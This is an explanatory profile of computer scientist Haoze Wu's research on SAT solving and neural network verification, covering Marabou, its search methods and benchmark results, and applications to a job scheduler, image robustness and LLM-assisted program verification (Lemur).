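# Haoze Wu: from Stanford research on neural network verification to Amherst College

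## Education and the first version of Marabou, to 2019

Haoze Wu is an assistant professor of computer science at Amherst College in Massachusetts and a main developer of Marabou, an open-source program that proves or refutes statements about neural networks. Wu also goes by Andrew Wu, but all of Wu's papers use the name Haoze. The computer science bibliography dblp lists this Wu as *Haoze Wu 0001* and points to two other people of the same name at Chinese universities. Min Wu, a frequent co-author at Stanford, is a different person.

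Wu's CV describes two threads of research. One uses automated reasoning, meaning programs that derive logical conclusions, to check systems that contain neural networks. The other uses machine learning to improve the reasoning programs. Marabou belongs to the first thread, but Wu started with the second.

### Davidson College and the move to Stanford

Wu graduated from Davidson College in North Carolina in 2018 with a degree in mathematics and philosophy. Raghuram Ramanujan and David Robb were Wu's advisors. In 2017, Wu held two research internships, one at the University of Minnesota with Gopalan Nadathur and Mary Southern, and the other at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Kaiserslautern, Germany, with Marko Doko and Viktor Vafeiadis.

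Wu's first paper dates from the same year and came out of a student research competition. It concerns SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula of true/false variables can be made true. A SAT solver typically picks a variable, fixes its value and simplifies the formula, then repeats, backing up whenever it reaches a contradiction (a "conflict"). The well-known solver Minisat always tries "false" first. *Improving SAT-solving with Machine Learning* (Wu, 2017) tried to replace that default with a choice based on predictions. A simple statistical model used ten features to predict whether a random formula had a solution, with 70 to 78% accuracy. For each variable, the program set the value to true, fixed a few other variables at random, used the model to estimate the probability of a solution, and averaged the estimates over many trials. It did the same for false and chose the value with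 the higher average.

The method correctly set 78% of the variables that have the same value in every solution, and conflicts fell by 23% on average. But it had fewer conflicts than plain Minisat in only 55% of the test cases, and the preparation took more time than it saved.

In 2018 Wu began a doctorate at Stanford under Clark Barrett, who had moved there from New York University two years earlier. Barrett's official Stanford profile describes him as an early pioneer of hardware verification, neural network verification and satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). SMT extends SAT solving to formulas that also contain arithmetic or other theories, and Stanford credits Barrett's 2003 dissertation with introducing the technique. His group applies such methods to software, hardware and machine learning systems.

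Barrett also directs the Stanford Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur), which develops theory, algorithms and tools for automated reasoning and applies them to practical problems. Centaur had its own day at Stanford's *AI Safety, Centaur, and Data Science Affiliates Program Annual Meeting* in July 2022, but this does not show that the center existed in 2018. Wu's CV names Barrett as adviser but lists no post at Centaur.

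### Learning to generate SAT problems

Wu kept working with Ramanujan after leaving Davidson. SAT solver developers need formulas to test their solvers on, but formulas from real tasks, such as circuit checking and planning, are scarce. Random formulas are easy to make but a poor substitute, because the solvers that do best on them are often not the best on industrial problems.

In *Learning to Generate Industrial SAT Instances* (2019), Wu and Ramanujan turned a real formula into a graph, with a node for each literal (a variable or its negation) and an edge between any two literals that share a clause (a group of literals joined by "or"). A generative neural network learned the shape of the graph and produced new ones like it. Different formulas can have the same graph. For example, the single clause (p or q or r) gives the same three edges as the three clauses (p or q), (q or r) and (p or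 r). To turn a graph back into a formula, the program therefore had to search for a plausible set of clauses. On a circuit-fault benchmark, the generated formulas matched the original on a range of graph measures while sharing only 14% of its clauses on average, but they were often easier to solve than the original.

*G2SAT*, which followed later in 2019, removed the ambiguity by giving each clause its own node and linking it to the literals it contains, so that each graph corresponds to exactly one formula. Jiaxuan You and Wu were equal first authors, and Barrett, Ramanujan and Jure Leskovec were co-authors.

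To get training data, the program takes a real formula apart. It picks a clause node at random, splits it in two, divides its edges between the new nodes, and repeats until every clause node has a single edge. A clause of three literals needs two such splits. Reversing the splits rebuilds the formula by merging nodes. Each split supplies a pair of nodes that belong together, and the program adds a mismatched pair for contrast. A graph neural network learns to distinguish the two kinds of pair. It computes a vector for each node from the node's surroundings and estimates the chance that nodes u and v belong together as σ(h_u · h_v), where h_u and h_v are their vectors and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

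Generation starts from the fragments of a dismantled formula. The program draws random pairs of these fragments, rejects any whose merger would put a variable and its negation in one clause, and merges the pair with the highest score. It repeats this for as many steps as the dismantling took. Always choosing the highest-scoring pair skews the output away from the distribution the network learned, according to the paper, but sampling properly was too slow.

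The ten training formulas were small, with 82 to 1,122 variables. Across several graph measures, G2SAT's relative error was on average 24% lower than that of older, hand-designed generators. The team also ran six solvers on the generated formulas, three that had done best on application problems in the 2018 SAT competition and three that had done best on random ones. The application solvers did better, as they do on real formulas. The same was true for formulas from one of the hand-designed generators, so this test does not show that G2SAT improves on that generator.

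The most practically promising result came from tuning Glucose, a popular solver. The team tried 15 combinations of two settings and kept whichever ran fastest on a set of practice formulas. The settings chosen with G2SAT's formulas solved 22 unseen real problems in 2,190 seconds, 18% less than the 2,679 seconds taken with settings chosen on the ten real training formulas. The best rival generator reduced the time by only about 2%. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. The two winning combinations differ in a single number (0.99 instead of 0.9 for a setting that affects which learned clauses the solver discards), and one good pick from 15 could be luck. The team describes the experiment as limited in scale.

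A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, was harsher. The reviewer objected that the paper's formulas were tiny, while most real ones are huge. A more serious objection was that the solver rankings might have held up simply because the generated formulas had barely changed from the originals. The published paper gives a partial answer. After training on formulas of at most 4,555 clauses, G2SAT produced formulas of 13,028 to 27,360 clauses with similar structure, which cannot be near copies. But the rankings and the tuning result came from formulas of the original size, so the second objection still has some force.

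### What a verification query asks

Marabou deals with neural networks instead of formulas, but the difficulty is much the same. Each neuron in a network takes a weighted sum z of values from the previous layer, and in many networks it then applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU has two phases, active when it outputs z and inactive when it outputs 0. A verification query specifies a set of allowed inputs and an output, usually an unwanted one. The query is satisfiable if some allowed input makes the network produce that output, and such an input is called a counterexample. The query is unsatisfiable if no allowed input does so.

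Once the phase of every ReLU is known, only linear constraints remain, and fast methods exist for those. The number of combinations is the problem. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n of them, and for 300 ReLUs that number has 91 digits. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that no clever shortcut is likely to work in every case, because ReLUs can imitate SAT. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, then

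1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. That is a three-literal clause. A program that settles every verification query can therefore also solve SAT, and the problem is NP-complete, like SAT itself.

In a toy example, x lies between −1 and 1, and two neurons both compute ReLU(x), giving outputs a₁ and a₂. The outputs are always equal, so a₁ − a₂ cannot reach 0.25, but a verifier has to derive this from the constraints.

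A convex relaxation takes little computation, so it is worth trying first. It is a simpler set of linear constraints that allows every true behaviour of the network and some false ones. For a ReLU with input x between −1 and 1, the usual constraints are a ≥ 0, a ≥ x and a ≤ (x + 1)/2, which form a triangle containing the function's graph. If the relaxed query had no solution, the original would have none either. Here the relaxation allows x = 0, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0, a difference of 0.5. No real run of the network gives those values, because ReLU(0) is 0, so the relaxation doesn't settle whether a counterexample exists.

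The next step is a case split, which divides the query in two by fixing one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other. If the first ReLU is active, x is at least 0 and a₁ = x. Bound propagation, which computes layer by layer a range that must contain each neuron's value, then shows that the second ReLU's input is also at least 0, so a₂ = x and the difference is 0. If the first ReLU is inactive, x is at most 0 and both outputs are 0, so the difference is again 0. The difference does not reach 0.25 in either case, so the query is unsatisfiable.

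One split was enough, even though two ReLUs have four combinations of phases. Branch-and-bound is a search that alternates bound propagation with case splits until every part is settled. It can be sound (it never gives a wrong answer) and complete (it settles every query if given enough time). But it can take too long, so much of the research in this field aims to reduce the number of splits.

### Reluplex

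Reluplex was an early and influential attempt at this. It was the work of Guy Katz, Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who were all at Stanford in 2017. Wu was not involved. Katz has since moved to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", the standard algorithm for linear constraints.

Simplex looks for values that satisfy a set of linear equations while keeping every variable within its bounds. It starts with all variables at 0, which satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds, and then corrects one out-of-bounds variable at a time. Each equation expresses one variable in terms of others. To change the variable on the left, the algorithm rearranges the equation to move it to the right (a "pivot"), then adjusts it and recalculates the variables that depend on it. This may push another variable out of bounds, which must then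 be corrected too. If a variable is out of bounds and no other variable in its equation can be adjusted within its own bounds to correct it, there is no solution.

Katz and colleagues extended this tolerance for temporary errors to the ReLUs. Each ReLU has one variable for its input and another for its output, and their values may temporarily be inconsistent. The algorithm fixes this by changing one to match the other, just as it would repair a broken bound. Their example is a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, and the query is whether the output can be at least 0.5. Every variable starts at 0, so the algorithm raises the output to 0.5. To satisfy the equation for the output, it then raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5, while that ReLU's input is still 0. Raising the input to 0.5 repairs the ReLU but breaks the equation linking the input to x, so the algorithm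 raises x to 0.5 too. The second ReLU's input is now −0.5, and its output is correctly 0. The algorithm has shown that x = 0.5 satisfies the query without splitting any ReLU into cases.

The 2017 program split on a ReLU only as a fallback, after repairing it five times, in the hope that most ReLUs would never need splitting. It also tightened bounds as it ran. After it had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often fixed the phases of the rest. When the program reached a contradiction, it found which split had caused it and could undo several splits at once.

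The method is sound and complete in theory, but the 2017 program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. The program checked the accumulated error regularly and rebuilt its equations when the error grew too large. According to the paper, this does not guarantee soundness, so an "unsatisfiable" result was strong evidence but not quite a proof.

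The test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to output advice for one of them, which is either that it is clear of conflict or that it should turn left or right, weakly or strongly. The original design used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified flight hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated verifiers had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons.

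In the *Reluplex* (2017) experiments, general-purpose tools did badly even on simple queries. Of eight satisfiable ones, two leading SMT solvers solved none within four hours, two others solved two each, and the commercial optimizer Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. It then proved that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in specified situations with an intruder directly ahead. It also found an input for which one network's output did not match the lookup table. Simulations had shown signs of this error, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

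Other queries were slow. One property limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, which took about 110 hours of computing in total, but ran out of time on the other four. These networks were tiny even by the standards of 2017. Still, the ACAS Xu queries became a common benchmark for verifiers, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a verification framework for convolutional networks, builds on Reluplex.

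### The 2019 version of Marabou

Marabou began as a from-scratch rewrite of Reluplex, according to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024). *The Marabou Framework for Verification and Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* introduced it at the Computer Aided Verification conference in New York in July 2019. The paper has 13 authors, with Katz first, Wu ninth and Barrett last. Aleksandar Zeljić, who collaborated regularly with Wu in the following years, is tenth. Wu was then a first-year doctoral student, and the project had grown out of other people's work.

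Reluplex relied on an outside solver for its linear constraints, and passing queries between them took time, so Marabou included its own simplex solver. Marabou could also read models from TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, and accept queries written in Python.

Marabou could also handle activation functions other than ReLU, provided they were made of straight pieces and a programmer supplied a few operations for each. One operation checked whether the current values fit the function. Another listed possible repairs. For a ReLU with input −5 and output 3, the repairs were to change the input to 3 or the output to 0. A third listed the linear cases into which the function could be split. The first version included ReLU and the maximum function, and programmers could add others without changing the main search.

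Marabou made a bigger change by keeping track of the network's layout. Reluplex had tightened bounds one constraint at a time, while Marabou could also express a neuron's bounds as formulas in the network's inputs. These formulas preserve relationships between neurons that plain ranges lose. In the active half of the two-ReLU example, the plain ranges for a₁ and a₂ are both 0 to 1, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 1. But both equal x when written in terms of the input, so their difference is 0.

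Finally, Marabou could divide and conquer, splitting the range of allowed inputs into pieces if a query ran past a time limit. It then tried each piece with a longer limit and split again where necessary. In the ACAS Xu tests, it made four pieces at a time and raised the limit by half. Separate processors could work on separate pieces, but splitting often helped on a single machine too, because narrower input ranges give tighter bounds.

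On 180 ACAS Xu queries with four processor cores, Marabou generally outperformed Planet, a rival verifier, but generally did worse than ReluVal, another rival. The paper attributed this to ReluVal's stronger analysis of the network as a whole. With 64 cores, Marabou was faster than ReluVal on average and solved every ACAS Xu query within two hours.

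## Doctoral work on faster verification, 2020 to 2022

If bound propagation leaves n ReLUs undecided, a verifier may have to split the problem into 2^n cases and check each one. As a doctoral student, Wu was first author of two papers on this problem. The method in the 2020 paper divides the cases among many processors and aims to choose better splits. The 2022 method makes the work between splits more effective, so the verifier needs fewer splits. With either method, the number of cases can still grow exponentially with n in the worst case.

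Katz, Barrett and Aleksandar Zeljić, who was also at Stanford, co-authored both papers. Corina Păsăreanu, of NASA's Ames Research Center and Carnegie Mellon University, co-authored only the 2020 paper. Wu's CV lists an internship in 2020 at CyLab, a Carnegie Mellon research institute, with Păsăreanu and another of the paper's co-authors, Divya Gopinath, as mentors. Păsăreanu and Wu also co-authored *DeepCert* (2021), which supplied the traffic-sign tests for the 2022 paper.

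### Split-and-Conquer

The first version of Marabou could divide a query and work on the pieces separately. Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues turned this into a general algorithm, Split-and-Conquer, in *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020). Their inspiration was Cube-and-Conquer, which breaks very hard SAT problems into pieces for separate solvers.

The program divides the query into N₀ parts and puts them in a queue, each with a time limit T₀. Whenever a processor is free, it takes a part from the queue and tries to solve it. If the part is satisfiable, so is the whole query, and the program stops. If the part is unsatisfiable, the program discards it. If time runs out, the program divides the part into N smaller ones, multiplies their time limit by a factor F and puts them in the queue. The query is unsatisfiable if every part is. In the main experiments, N₀ was the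 number of processors, while N was 4 and F was 1.5, as in the 2019 tests, so the time limit after three such divisions was about 3.4 times the original.

The method is sound and complete if the underlying solver is and the parts together cover the whole query. But each timeout wastes work. Wu and colleagues proved that on an unsatisfiable query, fewer than 1/N of the attempts time out, provided N is no larger than N₀. If the attempts form a tree with the whole query at the top, each timeout adds N new attempts, so t timeouts give Nt + 1 attempts in total, and t/(Nt + 1) is less than 1/N. With N = 4, fewer than a quarter of the attempts time out. This limits the number of timeouts but not the time they take, and each one uses its full time limit.

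### Splitting on inputs or on phases

One way to divide a query is to split the range of an input, as the 2019 version did. If x₁ lies between −2 and 1, one part covers −2 to −0.5 and the other −0.5 to 1. This works well on ACAS Xu, whose networks have five inputs. But an image can have thousands of pixels, and halving one pixel's range usually does little to simplify the query.

The alternative is an ordinary case split on a ReLU, which fixes at least one phase in each part however many inputs there are. The program must choose the ReLU carefully, because Wu and colleagues found that after many splits, one part or even both took about as long as the original query. When processors work in parallel, the parts should also take similar amounts of time. In the paper's example, one split gives parts that take 10 and 300 seconds, and another gives parts that take 150 and 160. Both pairs total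 310 seconds, but two processors finish the balanced pair in 160 seconds and the other in 300.

Solving the parts just to compare them would defeat the purpose, so the paper introduces a cheap estimate called polarity. If a ReLU's input lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its polarity is

p = (u + l) / (u − l),

which lies between −1 and 1. For an input between −10 and 10 the polarity is 0, and a split leaves two ranges of equal width. For an input between −1 and 10 it is 9/11, or about 0.82. The inactive part then keeps only the narrow range from −1 to 0, which tends to give tight bounds in later layers and an easy problem. The active part keeps 0 to 10, most of the original range, and is probably almost as hard as the original query. A polarity near 0 therefore suggests two parts of similar difficulty. It is only a rough guide, since it ignores how strongly the ReLU influences the rest of the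 network. To allow for that, Marabou considered only the first 5% of undecided ReLUs, counting from the input side, because more of the network depends on the early ones. Among these it split on the one with polarity closest to 0.

Polarity also determines which phase the program tries first. It starts with the phase that has the wider range, where a counterexample is more likely. It uses the same rule when it repairs a ReLU. For example, if the input can range from −2 to 1 and is currently −1, but the output is currently 1, the program sets the output to 0 instead of raising the input to 1.

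Lopsided ReLUs make poor splits, but they can be useful before the search begins. In a step called iterative propagation, the program assumes that a ReLU is in its narrower phase and tries for up to two seconds to show that this is impossible. If it succeeds, the ReLU must be in the other phase and never needs a split. The program does this for every undecided ReLU and repeats the pass until it fixes nothing new.

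### Results on eight cores and in the cloud

The team tested these techniques on 680 queries, with a one-hour limit on each. Besides ACAS Xu, the queries covered networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images and networks that recognize handwritten digits. Most of the image queries tested whether small changes to the pixels could make the output badly wrong. The comparison included Neurify, a leading verifier that also runs in parallel. The table shows how many queries each program solved.

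| Program | ACAS Xu (180) | Taxiing (200) | Digits (300) | Total (680) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, one core | 141 | 175 | 151 | 467 |
| Marabou, eight cores, input splits | 175 | 144 | 97 | 416 |
| Marabou, eight cores, ReLU splits | 170 | 181 | 203 | 554 |
| Marabou, eight cores, all techniques | 176 | 184 | 214 | 574 |
| Neurify, eight cores | 172 | 181 | 180 | 533 |

On the image networks, Marabou solved fewer queries on eight cores with input splits than on one core without them. With ReLU splits, it solved more on eight cores than on one, and these splits account for most of the overall gain. The "all techniques" version used input splits for ACAS Xu and ReLU splits for images, along with iterative propagation and the rule for which phase to try first.

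On two ACAS Xu properties, the one-core version of Marabou and the eight-core version with input splits both solved all 45 queries. The eight-core version was 3.7 times as fast on one property and 4.5 times as fast on the other, well short of an eightfold speed-up.

Neurify solved fewer queries overall but was often much faster. It proved 133 ACAS Xu queries unsatisfiable in 1,438 seconds in total, while the full version of Marabou needed 53,717 seconds for 131. Iterative propagation also slowed Marabou down on easy queries and helped only on those that took more than about 500 seconds.

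In a preliminary experiment, the team ran Split-and-Conquer on Amazon's cloud service with between 4 and 1,000 workers, using input splits on five hard, unsatisfiable ACAS Xu queries. The running time fell steadily as workers were added, up to more than a hundred, and the gains shrank only when a query was down to a few minutes. The paper left open whether ReLU splits scale as well.

Binarized networks save memory and energy by restricting many weights and neuron outputs to 1 or −1. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extended Marabou to verify them, including partly binarized networks, which earlier SAT-based methods could not handle. Polarity was also useful for these networks. On 500 queries about a fully binarized digit-recognition network, Marabou solved 458 with polarity-based splits and 218 with input splits.

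### A cost for broken ReLUs

Better case splits do not help with the work between them. Reluplex repaired ReLUs one at a time, and these repairs could repeat in a cycle until the program made a split.

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, replaced these local repairs with a single cost to minimize. For a ReLU with input z and output a, the error is

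E = min(a − z, a).

A ReLU's error is the smaller of a − z (the error if it is supposed to be active) and a (the error if it is supposed to be inactive). The convex relaxation already ensures that a is at least 0 and at least z, so the error is never negative, and it is 0 only if a = max(0, z). The cost, or sum of infeasibilities, is the total error over all ReLUs.

In the earlier example with two identical ReLUs, where a₁ − a₂ had to reach 0.25, the relaxation allowed x = 0, a₁ = 0.5 and a₂ = 0. The first ReLU's error is min(0.5 − 0, 0.5) = 0.5 and the second's is 0, so the cost is 0.5. Lowering a₁ to 0.25 reduces the cost to 0.25, the lowest value the relaxation allows. In the example from *Reluplex*, with ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the cost is 0 at the solution x = 0.5, because the errors are min(0.5 − 0.5, 0.5) = 0 and min(0 + 0.5, 0) = 0.

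When the cost is zero, the values always form a real counterexample. They satisfy the relaxation's linear constraints, which include the allowed input range, the weighted sums and the unwanted output. A cost of zero means they also satisfy every ReLU, so they are exactly what the network would compute from that input.

### Random search with DeepSoI

Linear solvers cannot minimize this cost directly, because each ReLU contributes the smaller of two expressions. If the program chooses one of the two for each ReLU, the cost becomes linear and easy to minimize. But n ReLUs allow 2^n combinations, so the original difficulty remains. The paper's algorithm, DeepSoI, samples combinations instead of trying them all.

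The program begins by solving the relaxation. If that does not settle the query, it chooses an expression for each ReLU according to the phase that the solution suggests, and minimizes the resulting linear cost function. It then picks a ReLU at random, switches its expression and minimizes again. The program keeps the switch if the new minimum is no higher, and otherwise keeps it with probability exp(−βd), where d is the increase and β was 10 in the experiments. An increase of 0.1 therefore has a 37% chance of acceptance, and an increase of 0.5 has less than 1%. Accepting some increases helps the search escape combinations that are better than all their neighbors but not the best overall.

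The search stops when it reaches zero or has rejected a set number of switches, which was two in the main experiments. Stopping without reaching zero doesn't prove the query unsatisfiable, because an untried combination might still reach it. The example with identical ReLUs has just four combinations, each with a minimum of 0.25, so trying them all would prove the query unsatisfiable. With hundreds of undecided ReLUs, there are far too many combinations to try. Given unlimited time, the search would find any counterexample with a probability approaching 1, but the paper doesn't guarantee how long this would take.

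DeepSoI therefore runs inside branch-and-bound. When the search fails, the verifier makes a case split and runs DeepSoI again on each part. The procedure remains complete because the case splits eventually settle anything the random search leaves unresolved.

The failed search still helps to choose the next split. Every time the program tries switching a ReLU's expression, it records the size of the change in the minimum cost, Δ, and updates a running score for that ReLU:

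new score = γ × old score + (1 − γ) × Δ.

Wu and colleagues set γ to 0.5 in their experiments, so the latest change counts as much as all the earlier ones together. The verifier splits on the ReLU with the highest score, a rule they call pseudo-impact. Fixing an influential ReLU should either lower the cost, which brings the verifier closer to a counterexample, or raise it, which brings it closer to a proof. Early scores are unreliable because they are based on few trials, so the verifier uses a fixed rule for the first few levels of splits.

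### Comparison with other verifiers

The 2022 tests used 990 queries on 11 networks with 512 to 5,196 ReLUs. Each query was given one processor thread and one hour. Most of the improvement came from DeepSoI itself. A version of Marabou that only solved the relaxation and split by the 2020 rule settled 463 queries. Adding DeepSoI raised this to 711, and replacing the 2020 rule with pseudo-impact raised it to 730. Running the two DeepSoI versions in parallel settled 742, because each settled some queries that the other did not.

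ERAN, one of the top performers in the 2021 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), solved 663 queries in its better configuration. It beat the version of Marabou that solved 730 on three of the 11 networks, including one digit network where it solved 76 queries to Marabou's 70. ERAN also solved more queries when the time limit was under 30 seconds, probably because DeepSoI spends longer at each step. Marabou's lead depended heavily on a few networks, and almost half of it came from a single taxiing network, where Marabou solved 71 queries to ERAN's 40.

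The tests also compared Marabou with Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, run on an exact description of the network. Gurobi solved 673 queries and did better than Marabou on four networks. Marabou used Gurobi to solve its linear problems in these tests. PeregriNN, a verifier that also guides its search with a cost function, ran only on the three digit-recognition networks, where it solved 121 queries and Marabou solved 136.

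Wu and colleagues left out verifiers that run on graphics processors, such as α-β-CROWN, reasoning that comparing them with Marabou, which ran on ordinary processors, would be unfair. That is reasonable for judging the method, but the results do not show that Marabou was the fastest verifier available, and Wu and colleagues did not claim that it was.

DeepSoI was especially good at finding counterexamples, including some that AutoAttack, a leading attack program, missed. The team used AutoAttack to look for the smallest change that would make a network misread a digit. Marabou then searched for smaller changes, lowering the limit on their size by 2% at a time. It found a smaller change in 53% of 120 cases, and in those cases the change was on average 26% smaller.

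DeepSoI later replaced the Reluplex procedure as Marabou's default, and Wu and colleagues reported in *Marabou 2.0* that it consistently did better in practice. Split-and-Conquer remained as a parallel mode that by default splits the input only for networks with ten inputs or fewer.

The case for pseudo-impact is weaker. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, found that it did much worse than polarity on ACAS Xu. On 170 safety queries, Marabou ran out of time 63 times with pseudo-impact and 27 times with polarity. On almost 3,000 queries about small input changes, it ran out of time 563 times with pseudo-impact and 144 times with polarity. A rule that Swisa and Katz trained on earlier queries beat both, with 23 timeouts on the first set and 122 on the second. All their runs used pseudo-impact's strategy for the first three levels of splits, so the difference comes from deeper in the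 search, where its scores should have been more reliable. ACAS Xu networks are small and have few inputs, unlike the image networks in the 2022 tests, and the better rule may well depend on the network. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, still call pseudo-impact the state-of-the-art rule in Marabou.

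## Uses of verification, language models and Marabou 2.0, 2022 to 2024

Most of the image queries in the 2020 and 2022 papers concerned small changes to pixels. These are easy to write as ranges, but they are often not what a network's users worry about. In later work, Wu and several co-authors put more effort into choosing what to prove, such as whether users can manipulate a scheduler or whether a classifier still works on foggy images.

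### The Decima job scheduler

The first of these studies came out of VMware Research, part of the software company VMware, where Wu interned in 2021 and 2023. Nina Narodytska mentored Wu both times, and Mahmood Sharif and Gagandeep Singh also did in 2021. All three wrote the study with Wu and Barrett.

Decima is a graph neural network, like the one in *G2SAT*, that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job is a graph of stages, some of which need the results of others. Decima scores every stage that could run next, and the cluster runs the one with the highest score.

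A scheduler is strategy-proof if users cannot gain by misstating what their jobs need. Simple schedulers such as first-in, first-out have this property, but Decima's design does not guarantee it. If exaggerating a job's needs moved it up the queue, users would have a reason to exaggerate, and everyone could wait longer.

In *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers*, Wu, Barrett and colleagues (2022) turned this property into verification queries. Each query covers a specific set of jobs and one job in it that Decima would not run next. For the stages of that job that could run next, its owner may multiply the estimated total duration and the number of tasks by factors from 1 to 20, as long as the average time per task does not fall. The query is satisfiable if such changes can make any of these stages outscore every candidate from the other jobs. If it is unsatisfiable, no exaggeration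 of this kind gets the job run next, though it may still change Decima's decision in other ways.

Decima had 140 layers when written out as an ordinary layered network, while existing verifiers typically handled fewer than 20. Bounds get looser with depth, so the team also ran bound propagation backward from the unwanted output. In their small example, the forward pass shows that one neuron's value lies between −0.1 and 1, while the backward pass shows that the unwanted output would require that value to be between −7.5 and −1.5. The ranges don't overlap, which proves the query unsatisfiable without any case splits. If the ranges do overlap, the program repeats both passes with the tighter bounds, then sends any query it still can't resolve to Gurobi. Forward passes and Gurobi alone settled 233 of 298 queries within an hour each. Adding the backward passes raised this to 275.

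Wu and colleagues report 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 undecided queries, which add up to 305, not 298. Either way, the property held in most cases. Each counterexample is a specific exaggeration that moves a job to the front. The failure rate does not show how easy Decima is to cheat in general, because the team deliberately picked cases in which the exaggerator's job ranked just behind the winner. Each proof also covers only one starting set of jobs.

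Exaggeration might help an owner later instead of at once, so the team also studied sequences of five decisions, with exaggeration of up to ten times. The program has to encode the network again after each decision, but it can reuse the parts for jobs that have not changed. This reuse let it list all the possible sequences for each of 55 starting states, 15 of which ran past the two-hour limit without it. The team then checked the property on the 30 states where a rougher encoding had produced impossible sequences. The property held in 22 of them. In the other eight, an owner whose job would not have run within five steps could make it do so by exaggerating. The team suggested that Decima's training might need adjustment.

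### Robustness to fog and other real-world changes

Fog is harder to specify than an exaggerated task count, which is a range of numbers. *DeepCert* had covered brightness and uniform haze, which simple formulas can describe, but no such formula describes all the ways snow can cover a street sign.

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, let a second neural network define the allowed images. Wu, Teruhiro Tagomori, Alexander Robey and Fengjun Yang were equal first authors. Their generative model G takes a clean image x and a list of numbers, and produces an altered version of the image. The allowed images are

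S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where μ(x) is a typical setting of those numbers for the image, σ(x) is their usual spread, and a larger δ allows more unusual alterations. The team joined the generator to the classifier to make one network with z as its input. The query is whether any z of size at most δ leads to a wrong label.

The generators end in sigmoid functions, 1/(1 + e^(−v)). A case split reduces a ReLU to a straight line, but a sigmoid is still curved after a split, so splits alone can never represent it exactly. The program therefore starts with a loose convex relaxation and uses Marabou to search for a counterexample. If there is none, the classifier is safe on all the allowed images. If there is one, the program checks whether the counterexample's sigmoid values are correct.

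Suppose a sigmoid's input v lies between −2 and 2, and the counterexample gives an output of 0.6 at v = 0, where the true output is 0.5. The program can then add an upper bound made of two straight pieces, 0.5 + 0.19v for negative v and 0.5 + 0.25v for positive v. The true curve never rises above this bound, but the false point does, so it is excluded when Marabou tries again.

The improvement was modest. For one pair of networks and slanted ("sheared") digits, the largest δ that the method could certify averaged 0.157, compared with 0.139 for branch-and-bound with a fixed relaxation and 0.104 for bound propagation alone. The refinement also raised the average time from 8 seconds to 84.

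The more useful finding was a difference between classifiers that accuracy alone would not have shown. Two training methods gave almost the same accuracy on generated sheared digits, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the team could certify 37.0% of images for the first classifier and 73.8% for the second.

A proof of this kind covers only what the generative model can produce, so if the model never produces a certain kind of fog, the proof does not cover it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but say that a failed proof yields a counterexample, which people can examine to decide whether the classifier is wrong or the generator has drawn something unrealistic and needs more training data. A successful proof still covers a large class of images. Earlier theorems also show that a well-trained generator can come close to the real changes, but the team concedes that the theorems' assumptions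 may fail in practice and wants people to check the generated images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also calls for this check.

This answer works better for failed proofs than for successful ones. A counterexample can expose a bad generator, but a successful proof produces no image to inspect, so a missing kind of weather can go unnoticed. The experiments could not show how serious this is because they used fog generated by image-processing code, not real fog.

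### Lemur

Wu's second VMware internship led to work that used machine learning to help a verifier, instead of using a verifier to check neural networks. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) combined a language model with existing tools that check ordinary C programs. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

A program verifier tries to prove that a condition holds at a certain line in every possible run. Loops make this difficult because they can repeat a huge number of times. The standard remedy is to find an invariant, a condition that is true every time the program reaches a given line, and use it to prove the original condition. Finding a useful invariant takes some insight, so Lemur uses a language model to guess invariants.

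In the paper's example, x starts at 0, a loop keeps adding 4, and the goal is to prove that x is never 30. In the 2023 software verification competition, 19 of the 24 tools failed on a similar task, despite its apparent simplicity. Suppose the model first proposes that x is always even. That is true but doesn't help, because 30 is also even. Lemur then prompts the model for a stronger property, and the model proposes that x is always a multiple of 4. The verifier confirms that the goal follows, because 30 is not a multiple of 4. It must then prove that x is always a multiple of 4, which is easy because 0 is a multiple of 4 and adding 4 to a multiple of 4 gives another.

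The second check prevents false proposals from leading to wrong proofs. Suppose the model proposes that x always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The goal also follows from this, since 30 leaves a remainder of 2. But the proposal is false at the start, when x is 0, so the verifier cannot prove it and Lemur has to repair or replace it. Refutations are also safe because an assumption can only cut some runs short, so any violation that remains also occurs in the original program.

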